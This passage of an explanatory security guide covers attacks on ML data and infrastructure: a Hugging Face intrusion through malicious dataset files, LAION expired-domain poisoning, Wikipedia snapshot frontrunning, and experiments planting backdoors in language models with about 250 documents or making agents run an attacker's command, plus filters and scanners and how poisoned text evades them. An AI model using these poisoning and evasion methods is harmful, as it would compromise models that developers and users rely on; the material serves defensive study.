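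Whether a schema check could also have caught the HDF5 read depends on where the local path was. noze describes it as part of the dataset's configuration, where a rule that all paths must stay inside the repository would have caught it. Heber and ZenML say that the local paths were in the HDF5 files, which fits the timeline's description of an external storage read. If so, the configuration could have passed the check by pointing to an ordinary-looking HDF5 file in the repository. A hub would need to check both the configuration and the HDF5 files for outside paths, and run a similar check on every other format it accepts.

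### Limiting the damage when a scan misses

Few services will have rules for every risky feature of every format, so a malicious file will sometimes pass. The damage then depends on what the worker can reach.

Suppose the complaints company lets clients upload their own complaints and shows each client a preview. In the simplest design, the web service opens the uploaded files itself, and its environment settings contain the database password and the key for the labelling service. A single malicious HDF5 file could expose both the password and the key in the preview.

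A safer design starts a new container for each upload. The container holds the uploaded files and the software needed to read them, but no passwords. It writes the records to a plain table, and the company then deletes the container. A second program, which never opens the upload, checks the table and displays it. An HDF5 file that pointed to the container's settings would then produce a preview with nothing valuable in it. For uploads that might run code, a virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, because containers on the same machine share its operating system.

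Companies should isolate any program that opens untrusted files. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises isolating whatever executes code, which is too narrow for this case because the HDF5 read exposed the worker's secrets without executing any of the intruder's code.

Removing passwords from the settings may not be enough in the cloud, because cloud machines usually have a metadata service, an internal address where programs can request temporary credentials. Code running in a container may be able to request them too, unless an administrator blocks the address. Hugging Face blocked it for its containers only after the intrusion. The block would have made the template injection much less useful, but it would not have affected the HDF5 read, which could open files but not make requests.

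Restricting the network also helps mainly against code execution. A dataset worker has to fetch uploads and store results, but a firewall can block almost everything else, including the rest of the company's internal network. It can't stop a secret the worker already has from leaving through a permitted connection. The contents of the local files left through the service's normal output, and the intruder later received the results of commands through Hugging Face's API and datasets on the Hub, both of which a dataset worker may need to reach. If the company can make only one of these changes at first, it should remove the worker's credentials, since that protects against both entry points.

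Hugging Face stopped evaluating templates in dataset configurations and rebuilt the affected systems. It also gave each cluster (a group of servers managed together) its own credentials, because a single shared one had given the intruder access to several clusters, and began replacing long-lived credentials with ones tied to the identity of each program. In the closing passage of the timeline, which skybrian quotes, Hugging Face calls the individual weaknesses familiar and says a capable human attacker could have found them too.

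The company's monitoring detected the intrusion, and an AI system connected the warning signs but did not rate them as critical. It therefore did not alert the on-call staff, and the intruder had much of a weekend to work. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

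## Web datasets whose contents change after they are listed: the LAION and Wikipedia experiments

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. LAION-400M, compiled by the non-profit group LAION, lists 408 million images on about 5.6 million domains (site names such as `example.com`). Curators publish lists partly because the images would fill hundreds of terabytes, and partly because of copyright and privacy.

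The image a user downloads may differ from the one the curator inspected. Naming an exact revision of the dataset's repository doesn't prevent this, because that fixes the list of addresses and captions but not the images. A scanner looking for hidden code would find only the addresses and captions.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an outsider could have exploited this cheaply. They also found a related weakness in the copies of Wikipedia used to train many language models.

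### Expired domains

When a domain's owner stops renewing it, anyone can register the name and control what every address on it returns. If a dataset lists images on that domain, the new owner can replace the images but not their captions, which are stored in the list itself. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the user see different versions of the dataset.

They examined ten datasets, looking up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, then worked out what share of each dataset's images a buyer could control for $1,000. The last two columns are minimum figures:

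| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images $1,000 could buy | Full downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
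| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The paper's text gives a different range, 0.02% to 0.79%, left over from a first version that assumed a budget of $10,000. The later version also adds three datasets from 2023, and $1,000 would buy 0.01% to 0.02% of each.

The best-known figure is that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers apply this price to every dataset, but it is safer to cite it only for these two, since even $1,000 would have bought only about 0.01% of LAION-2B-en. When the researchers tested the attack on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images that had suitable captions was often enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture.

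Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists are exposed too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it came out and found that $1,000 would buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some domains had expired during that time.

### Whether anyone still downloads the lists

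Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, which totaled about 15 million a month. Many came from ordinary visitors and search crawlers, so the researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on the six domains, including some from each, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed images. For CC-3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses to 64.

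They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number was probably higher, because the rules miss anyone who spreads a download over several internet addresses or fetches only part of a list.

People still use such lists. According to *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), a download from the addresses in DataComp, a family of image lists, was under way in April 2026. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp lists from Hugging Face, including half a million in October 2024. Many of the people who downloaded the lists may never have fetched the images.

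Dead links can also change a dataset without any attacker. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collects 100,000 images from a list of about 1.8 million addresses and replaces each failed download with an image from another address on the list. Two teams that run it a year apart could train on different images. The program rejects incomplete files and error pages, but an intact picture from a domain's new owner would pass those checks.

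### How the researchers avoided doing harm

The researchers' servers returned a "not found" error for every image request, so people downloading a dataset lost no images they could otherwise have had. On each domain's home page, the researchers explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked for one back. They tested poisoned images only on their own copy of LAION-400M and never edited Wikipedia. They reported the weaknesses to the maintainers of all ten datasets and to Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia.

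They also searched for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They had the original images for CC-3M, and found one domain in it that had changed hands and now returned different pictures, which were advertisements shown by a domain reseller. In LAION-400M, 183 million images no longer closely matched the originals by August 2022. They checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious, but a sample of that size could easily miss a small attack on a few domains.

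### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots, twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies a page before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently.

At the time of the study, the program copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given page. An attacker could edit the page shortly before then and hope that nobody reverted the edit in time, which the researchers call frontrunning. In 18 months of public edit history, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The researchers compared this history with the predicted times and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

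The 6.5% figure is the average chance that one well-timed edit to an article would end up in the snapshot, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would mean trying to edit every article. The researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, repeats the figure without this caveat. For someone targeting a few particular articles, the chance per edit matters more, and repeated attempts would raise the chance of success.

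Of the 35 other Wikipedias that the researchers studied, 22 were more exposed than the English one, with rates as high as 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing of the copying easier to predict.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a full day, which they estimate would protect about 90% of articles from a badly timed or random edit. Or it could delay each snapshot by a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in that time. By their figures, editors catch half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism. Neither defence would stop an edit that looks correct to human editors.

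Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The 2025 guidance still describes the snapshots as taken at known times, though it may be relying on the 2023 study. A company that trains on Wikipedia can protect itself without waiting for a change by comparing a snapshot with the later edit history and leaving out text that editors soon removed.

### Checking each image against a hash

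For image lists, the researchers recommend the same kind of check that pip can make on packages:

1. When the curator collects an image, a program computes a hash of the exact file. The curator publishes the hash beside the address and caption.
2. When a user downloads the image, the user's program computes the hash again, before resizing the picture or changing it in any other way.
3. The program keeps the image if the two hashes match and discards it if they differ.

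Suppose the complaints company wants a model that recognises broken appliances in customers' photographs, and trains it from a public list. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

| Image | What has happened since the curator listed it | Listed hash | Hash on download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Nothing | `7c1e` | `7c1e` | Kept |
| Lamp | The domain expired and its new owner swapped the picture | `a094` | `52fb` | Discarded |
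| Toaster | The website compressed the picture to save space | `e83d` | `19c6` | Discarded |
| Iron | Nothing, but someone had planted the picture before the curator found it | `4b70` | `4b70` | Kept |

The check catches the swapped lamp, but it also discards the toaster, which looks the same as before. It accepts the iron, which was already harmful when the curator hashed it. As with packages, the company also has to get the hashes from a source it trusts.

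### Why users leave the check off

Harmless changes are very common. The researchers had the original files for CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A check that required matching hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

*RefinedGAW* (2026) reports a similar test on documents from German academic websites. On August 3, 2026, its developers tried to download a sample of the listed documents again. They recovered an identical file for 23% of the PDF records. The extracted text matched the stored text exactly for 8%, so in many cases the file was the same but the extracted text differed. A curator should hash the file as downloaded, because a hash of the processed text can fail to match when only the software has changed.

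A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to a picture. *WasteBench* (2026) describes one computed from a small grey copy of the picture, so resized versions usually get the same hash. It works well for finding duplicates, which is how *WasteBench* used it. It is a weak defence against poisoning, because an attacker can adjust a harmful picture until it has the required hash. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes.

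To find past attacks, the researchers looked for images that had changed on domains that had also changed hands. As a compromise, a company could discard only the changed images whose domains have new owners, and keep the rest, since some may only have been recompressed. This would miss a picture swapped on a hacked website, and looking up the owners of millions of domains would take time. For a product where mistakes have serious consequences, a smaller dataset with matching hashes is the better choice.

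### What maintainers changed

Before the study, only FaceScrub and PubFig had suitable hashes, and most popular programs for downloading them ignored the hashes. Six of the ten datasets added hashes afterwards: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

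The check is still optional. PyPI's *img2dataset* page shows that the program records a hash of each image by default but compares it with nothing. For a list that includes MD5 hashes, the user has to add these settings:

```text
--compute_hash "md5" --verify_hash '["md5","md5"]'
```

CommonPool, a DataComp list of 12.8 billion images, has included hashes since its release in 2023. *DataComp* (2023) states that its curators published the hashes to guard against poisoning, and that the dataset is too large for them to offer an archived copy. Carlini and colleagues added three 2023 datasets to their study, and none had hashes, although all three came out after the study's first version.

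LAION also used its hashes to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material. It withdrew its largest dataset, LAION-5B, in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found such links in it. LAION (2024) explains that it had computed the hashes because of the poisoning study, and that comparing them with lists from child-protection organisations allowed it to remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. It released the cleaned list as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

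LAION describes these as MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, while Carlini and colleagues mention SHA-256, which is stronger. MD5 is a poor choice for new lists because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so someone who supplies the original picture could prepare a harmful one with the same hash in advance. MD5 should still stop the buyer of an expired domain, who has the harder task of matching the hash of a picture somebody else made.

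Reviewers of the 2023 study objected that its attacks work only on datasets that lack standard protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. This was an overstatement, because CommonPool is an exception, but they were right that a known defence does little good if most people don't use it.

### Keeping a record of where data came from

A provenance record states where an item came from and what has happened to it since. For the lamp, the company's record might look like this:

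```json
{
  "list": "example-org/appliance-photos",
  "list_revision": "3f9a12c",
  "url": "https://example.com/lamp.jpg",
  "downloaded": "2026-11-14T09:20:00Z",
  "listed_hash": "a094",
  "downloaded_hash": "52fb",
  "decision": "discarded"
}
```

If the company later learns that a domain changed owners in March, it can find every image it downloaded from that domain after the change, then use its bill of materials to identify which models it trained on the dataset. It should also save the images so that it can retrain without downloading them again.

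*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) had already proposed authenticated records for data, software and models before the LAION study, because statistical tests for poisoned data miss attacks and raise false alarms. The 2025 guidance recommends signed records in which people can add entries but not change old ones. It also asks curators to download their own lists again periodically and to remove or review anything that has changed.

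Another approach is to build the hash into the dataset's address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs for detecting dog droppings, is available through networks that find files by a hash of their contents. If anyone changes the data, the address changes. This approach requires somebody to store and share the images, which the curators of the largest lists have been unable or unwilling to do.

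These records don't help if the harmful material was there from the start. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comments on web pages, which anyone may be able to write. They simulated planting comments and followed them through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Someone who tried to comment on every page would get comments into the training data from about 0.13% of them. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection.

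## Poisoned text with no code in it: the 250-document experiment

Poisoned documents can compromise a model without containing any code, and a small number may be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used about 250 such documents to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre.

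### How the experiment worked

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of general text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further for particular uses. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage would mean far more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker does need more documents to poison a larger model.

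The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

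Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Training on these documents could teach a model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training.

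They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gives the *i*-th token a probability of *p<sub>i</sub>*, the formula is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably worse.

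### What 250 documents did

The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

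For the smallest model, 250 documents may be close to the minimum needed for the attack to work. Anthropic's charts show its perplexity rising by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the other models. With 500 documents, the final increase was between roughly 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

The researchers tried a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. Ordinary tests did not expose the backdoor, as one poisoned model scored within a percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks.

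Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data included between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

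Larger models may even be easier to poison at this stage. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al.) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

### Whether a harmful backdoor would survive later training

Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious danger, and 13 billion parameters is fairly small by current standards. The backdoor also might not last, because developers train a model further before releasing it.

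Souly and colleagues tested this on the German backdoor by training the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and in Pythia the same kind of training almost removed it. But the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know that behaviour could not choose them so well. Continued pretraining on ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor more slowly.

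In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to work as agents that type commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 documents, and the backdoor survived later training on only clean data. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the harmful command for 92.7% of test requests and the smallest for 13.1%. These figures count a request if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance in a single attempt is lower. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's figure was 10.5%.

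When Hu and colleagues used the rare string and only 2,500 documents, the figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Similar amounts of poison produced gibberish reliably but a dangerous action only occasionally, so the gibberish result does not show that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

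Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues, who planted opinions through web comments, found that larger models kept less. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in their model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in those with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The two studies planted different things in models of different sizes, so it is unclear which trend applies to the largest models. Either way, a developer cannot rely on later training to remove the poison.

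### Filters for duplicates and odd text

Developers already filter web text, mostly to improve its quality. A duplicate filter removes documents that share most of their wording. It would remove 250 copies of the same page, but the documents in the experiment had different openings and different random endings.

An odd-text filter removes the documents with the highest perplexity. It would probably have caught the gibberish, although Souly and colleagues tested no filters. Crude poison can be easy to remove. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard NVIDIA quality classifier marked every poisoned document as low quality, though the test does not show how many useful documents it would also reject.

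Other poisoned text reads more smoothly than the clean data around it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of a perplexity filter on poisoned examples that imitated material for improving a model's benchmark scores. When set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of one group of poisoned examples and none of another, because the poisoned examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones.

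A related filter uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts each training example. In the same study, after training on the poisoned data, the model predicted almost every poisoned example better than the clean ones. Removing low-loss examples would have worked very well there, but the defender would have needed to know to remove those rather than the high-loss ones. Against some attacks, neither choice helps. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that taught a model biased refusals. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, no better than removing half at random.

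Quality filters also have trouble with text that is well formed but wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed false text and faulty code to web crawlers. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code files. Yet a public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6% of the service's files, almost the same as the 95.0% it kept of ordinary code from GitHub. These results show that such pipelines mostly check a document's form, although the errors are not backdoors. The researchers also found 564 documents from this service and similar tools already in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train models on.

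### Language-model judges

A developer can instead have a language model read each example and decide whether it is safe to train on. This can catch fluent text with a suspicious meaning, but the result depends heavily on how the model reaches its verdict. In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), which concerns models that several parties train together, a model used as a judge missed almost 86% of one type of poisoned answer when it gave an immediate verdict. When it reasoned step by step first, it missed 3.75% but rejected slightly more good answers.

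Language models are less reliable as judges when the judgment depends on whether a statement is true. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human checkers. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

Some poisoned text has no suspicious meaning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model write short answers to everyday questions while secretly favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the target, but other models trained on the rest still came to favour it. A judge that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. When GPT-4.1 was trained on the data favouring Catholicism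 with the flagged answers removed, it named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers, compared with 64% when a random tenth of the data was removed instead.

The test was partly circular because the researchers had used a similar judge to remove suspicious answers when they made the dataset, though a real attacker could do the same. A more important limit is that this attack, unlike the 250-document one, depends on the percentage of poisoned data, and the main tests used datasets in which every answer was poisoned. It mainly threatens someone who fine-tunes a model on a whole dataset from a stranger, and much less someone whose web crawl includes a few hundred bad pages.

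### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two older methods, both developed in 2018 to find backdoors with obvious triggers, look at how a model represents the data. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then runs each example through it and records the example's representation, a long list of numbers from inside the model.

Activation clustering compresses each of these lists to a few numbers and sorts the examples into two groups. If the model classifies poisoned examples by their trigger and clean ones by their meaning, the two kinds should end up in different groups. The defender then inspects the smaller group. But the method produces two groups even if the data is clean.

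Spectral signatures look for a direction in which a few examples stand out. Let *R(x<sub>i</sub>)* be the representation of example *i*, and *μ* the average of all the representations. The defender subtracts *μ* from each representation, which is called centring, and puts the results in the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top singular vector, *v*, is the direction of length 1 along which the examples vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection on that direction:

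$$s_i = \big((R(x_i)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores. Suppose five complaints have representations of only two numbers each, with an average of (3, 3):

| Complaint | Representation | After centring | Projection on *v* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 4 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| C | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
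| D | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| E | (7, 3) | (4, 0) | 4 | 16 |

The squares of the first centred numbers add up to 22, and the squares of the second add up to 6. The products of the two numbers in each row add up to 0, so the complaints vary most along the first number and *v* is (1, 0). Complaint E has by far the highest score, so the defender would remove it first. But E might be an honest complaint in an unusual dialect, and a poisoned complaint with the same representation as C would pass.

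*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on three models that write code from descriptions. The poisoned examples paired ordinary descriptions with insecure code and had no trigger. On clean data, the spectral method flagged about 10% of the examples. Clustering flagged 1% to 61%, depending on the model and settings. Both methods did better as the share of poison rose to 20%, but still missed many poisoned examples or flagged many clean ones.

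Semgrep, the code checker from the Kaggle study, did better than either because insecure code breaks existing rules. It would lose that advantage with poisoned prose. The test also put the 2018 methods at a disadvantage, since they rely on triggers and this attack had none.

Detection methods that rely on the directions in which documents vary most would probably struggle with pretraining data, even when the poison includes a trigger. If 250 documents in 260 million are poisoned, those directions are likely to reflect differences such as language and subject rather than the poison. The developer would also have to train a model before looking for the poison.

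### Detection and false-alarm rates

A detector can catch more poison simply by flagging more of everything, so *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a new filter for data that mixes images and text, reports both rates together. The table does the same for tests on language-model data:

| Method | Poison | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency filter | A strange word inserted in each example | 100% | 0% | Draganov and colleagues |
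| Word-frequency filter | Hidden preference | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | Draganov and colleagues |
| Language-model judge | A strange word inserted in each example | 100% | 6.0% | Draganov and colleagues |
| Language-model judge, not told of the attack | Hidden preference | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% | Draganov and colleagues |
| High-perplexity filter | Imitation benchmark material | 0–2.8% | Up to 5% | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* |
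| Spectral signatures | Insecure code, 5% of the data | 8–28% | About 10% | Improta |
| Semgrep | Insecure code, 5% of the data | 58% | 7% | Improta |

The word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset. It detects a strange inserted word perfectly, but does little better than chance on the hidden preference. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure with three other text detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations detected no poisoned examples.

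### Why a good filter can still give mostly false alarms

Even a filter much better than these would have difficulty with pretraining data. The largest model in the 250-document experiment read 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents while flagging only 0.1% of the clean ones:

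- The filter catches 250 × 0.90 = 225 poisoned documents.
- It also flags about 260,000,000 × 0.001 = 260,000 clean ones.
- Its precision is 225 / 260,225, or about 0.09%.

Only about one flag in 1,157 is correct. At a minute each, one person would need more than two working years to review them all. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one in 1.2 million clean documents. This is the base-rate problem, in which false alarms outnumber correct flags because the target is so rare.

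The developer could instead delete all the flagged documents without reading them. This would remove only 0.1% of the text and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment. Low precision matters much less if each mistake removes one web page out of millions. However, a filter for odd text could delete much of the training text in a rare language.

The attacker can also plant more documents. If a filter catches 90% of them, planting 2,500 would leave 250. *AI Integrity* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a training set of about 100 trillion tokens. An attacker would need to plant 29 million tokens if the filter caught 99% of the poison, and 287 million if it caught 99.9%. Even the larger amount is only about 0.0003% of the training set. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. That is probably right for an attacker who can generate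 pages cheaply, but each additional document also gives the developer another chance to notice the campaign.

### A small fine-tuning set is easier to check

The complaints dataset has only 40,000 records. If 90 are poisoned, the same filter catches 81 of them and wrongly flags about 40 clean ones, so 67% of its flags are correct. An employee could read all 121 flagged complaints in a morning. Even if the filter flagged 5% of the clean complaints, a small team could read the roughly 2,000 false alarms in a few days.

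The company could also skip the filter and read every complaint, which would take about 111 hours at ten seconds each. This would be worth doing for a model that makes important decisions, but people can overlook a pattern spread across many ordinary complaints. Two people could also label a random sample independently and compare their labels with those in the dataset to see whether a large share were wrong. This would be a poor way to find 90 poisoned records, because a random sample of 400 would contain only about one.

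The remaining nine poisoned complaints are fewer than the 50 to 90 it took to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo, but staying below that range does not guarantee safety with other models or training settings. In one experiment, the number needed for the German backdoor ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model.

### Inspect the data or test the model?

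Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender examines the data and the trained model. This supports inspecting the data, since the developer can search it repeatedly with new methods, and finding poisoned documents before training avoids having to retrain the model. A suspicious document may also help the developer find its source and other documents by the same author.

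However, many filters are public, so an attacker can test documents on them first. The hidden-preference attack also shows that some poison passes even when the defender knows how the attack works. Filters are still useful because they remove the easiest attacks.

The alternative is to test the trained model. This is the complaints company's only option for its base model, because it downloaded the model and may never see the pretraining data. But the trigger is hard to find. A program can try each of the 50,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary, but a three-token trigger could be any of 125 trillion sequences.

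Scanners therefore look for clues to the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and looks for phrases that recur. It identified 36 of 41 poisoned models that had a fixed response to the trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

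The method also depends on the model repeating its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of that assumption on a backdoor that responded to an obsession with fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

In *ToxScreen* (2026), a search that tries out single tokens ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the model's weights without running the model. This method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but the two models were small. In eight other models, trained to resist the method, the trigger did not rank first.

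Questioning a model can reveal a preference that is always active. Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourite things. A judge noticed something odd in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The questions worked much worse when the preference needed a trigger, so a model that passes such tests may still have a backdoor.

The complaints company should inspect its own 40,000 records, which it can do thoroughly, and run a backdoor scanner on the base model. It can also limit what a backdoor could do. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is. The complaints model runs no commands and only assigns a level of urgency, so the main danger is that it ranks some complaints wrongly. The company could check each month whether complaints about any one firm are ranked unusually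 low. This would catch a backdoor triggered by the firm's name, because honest customers also use the name, but not one triggered by a phrase that only the attacker knows.
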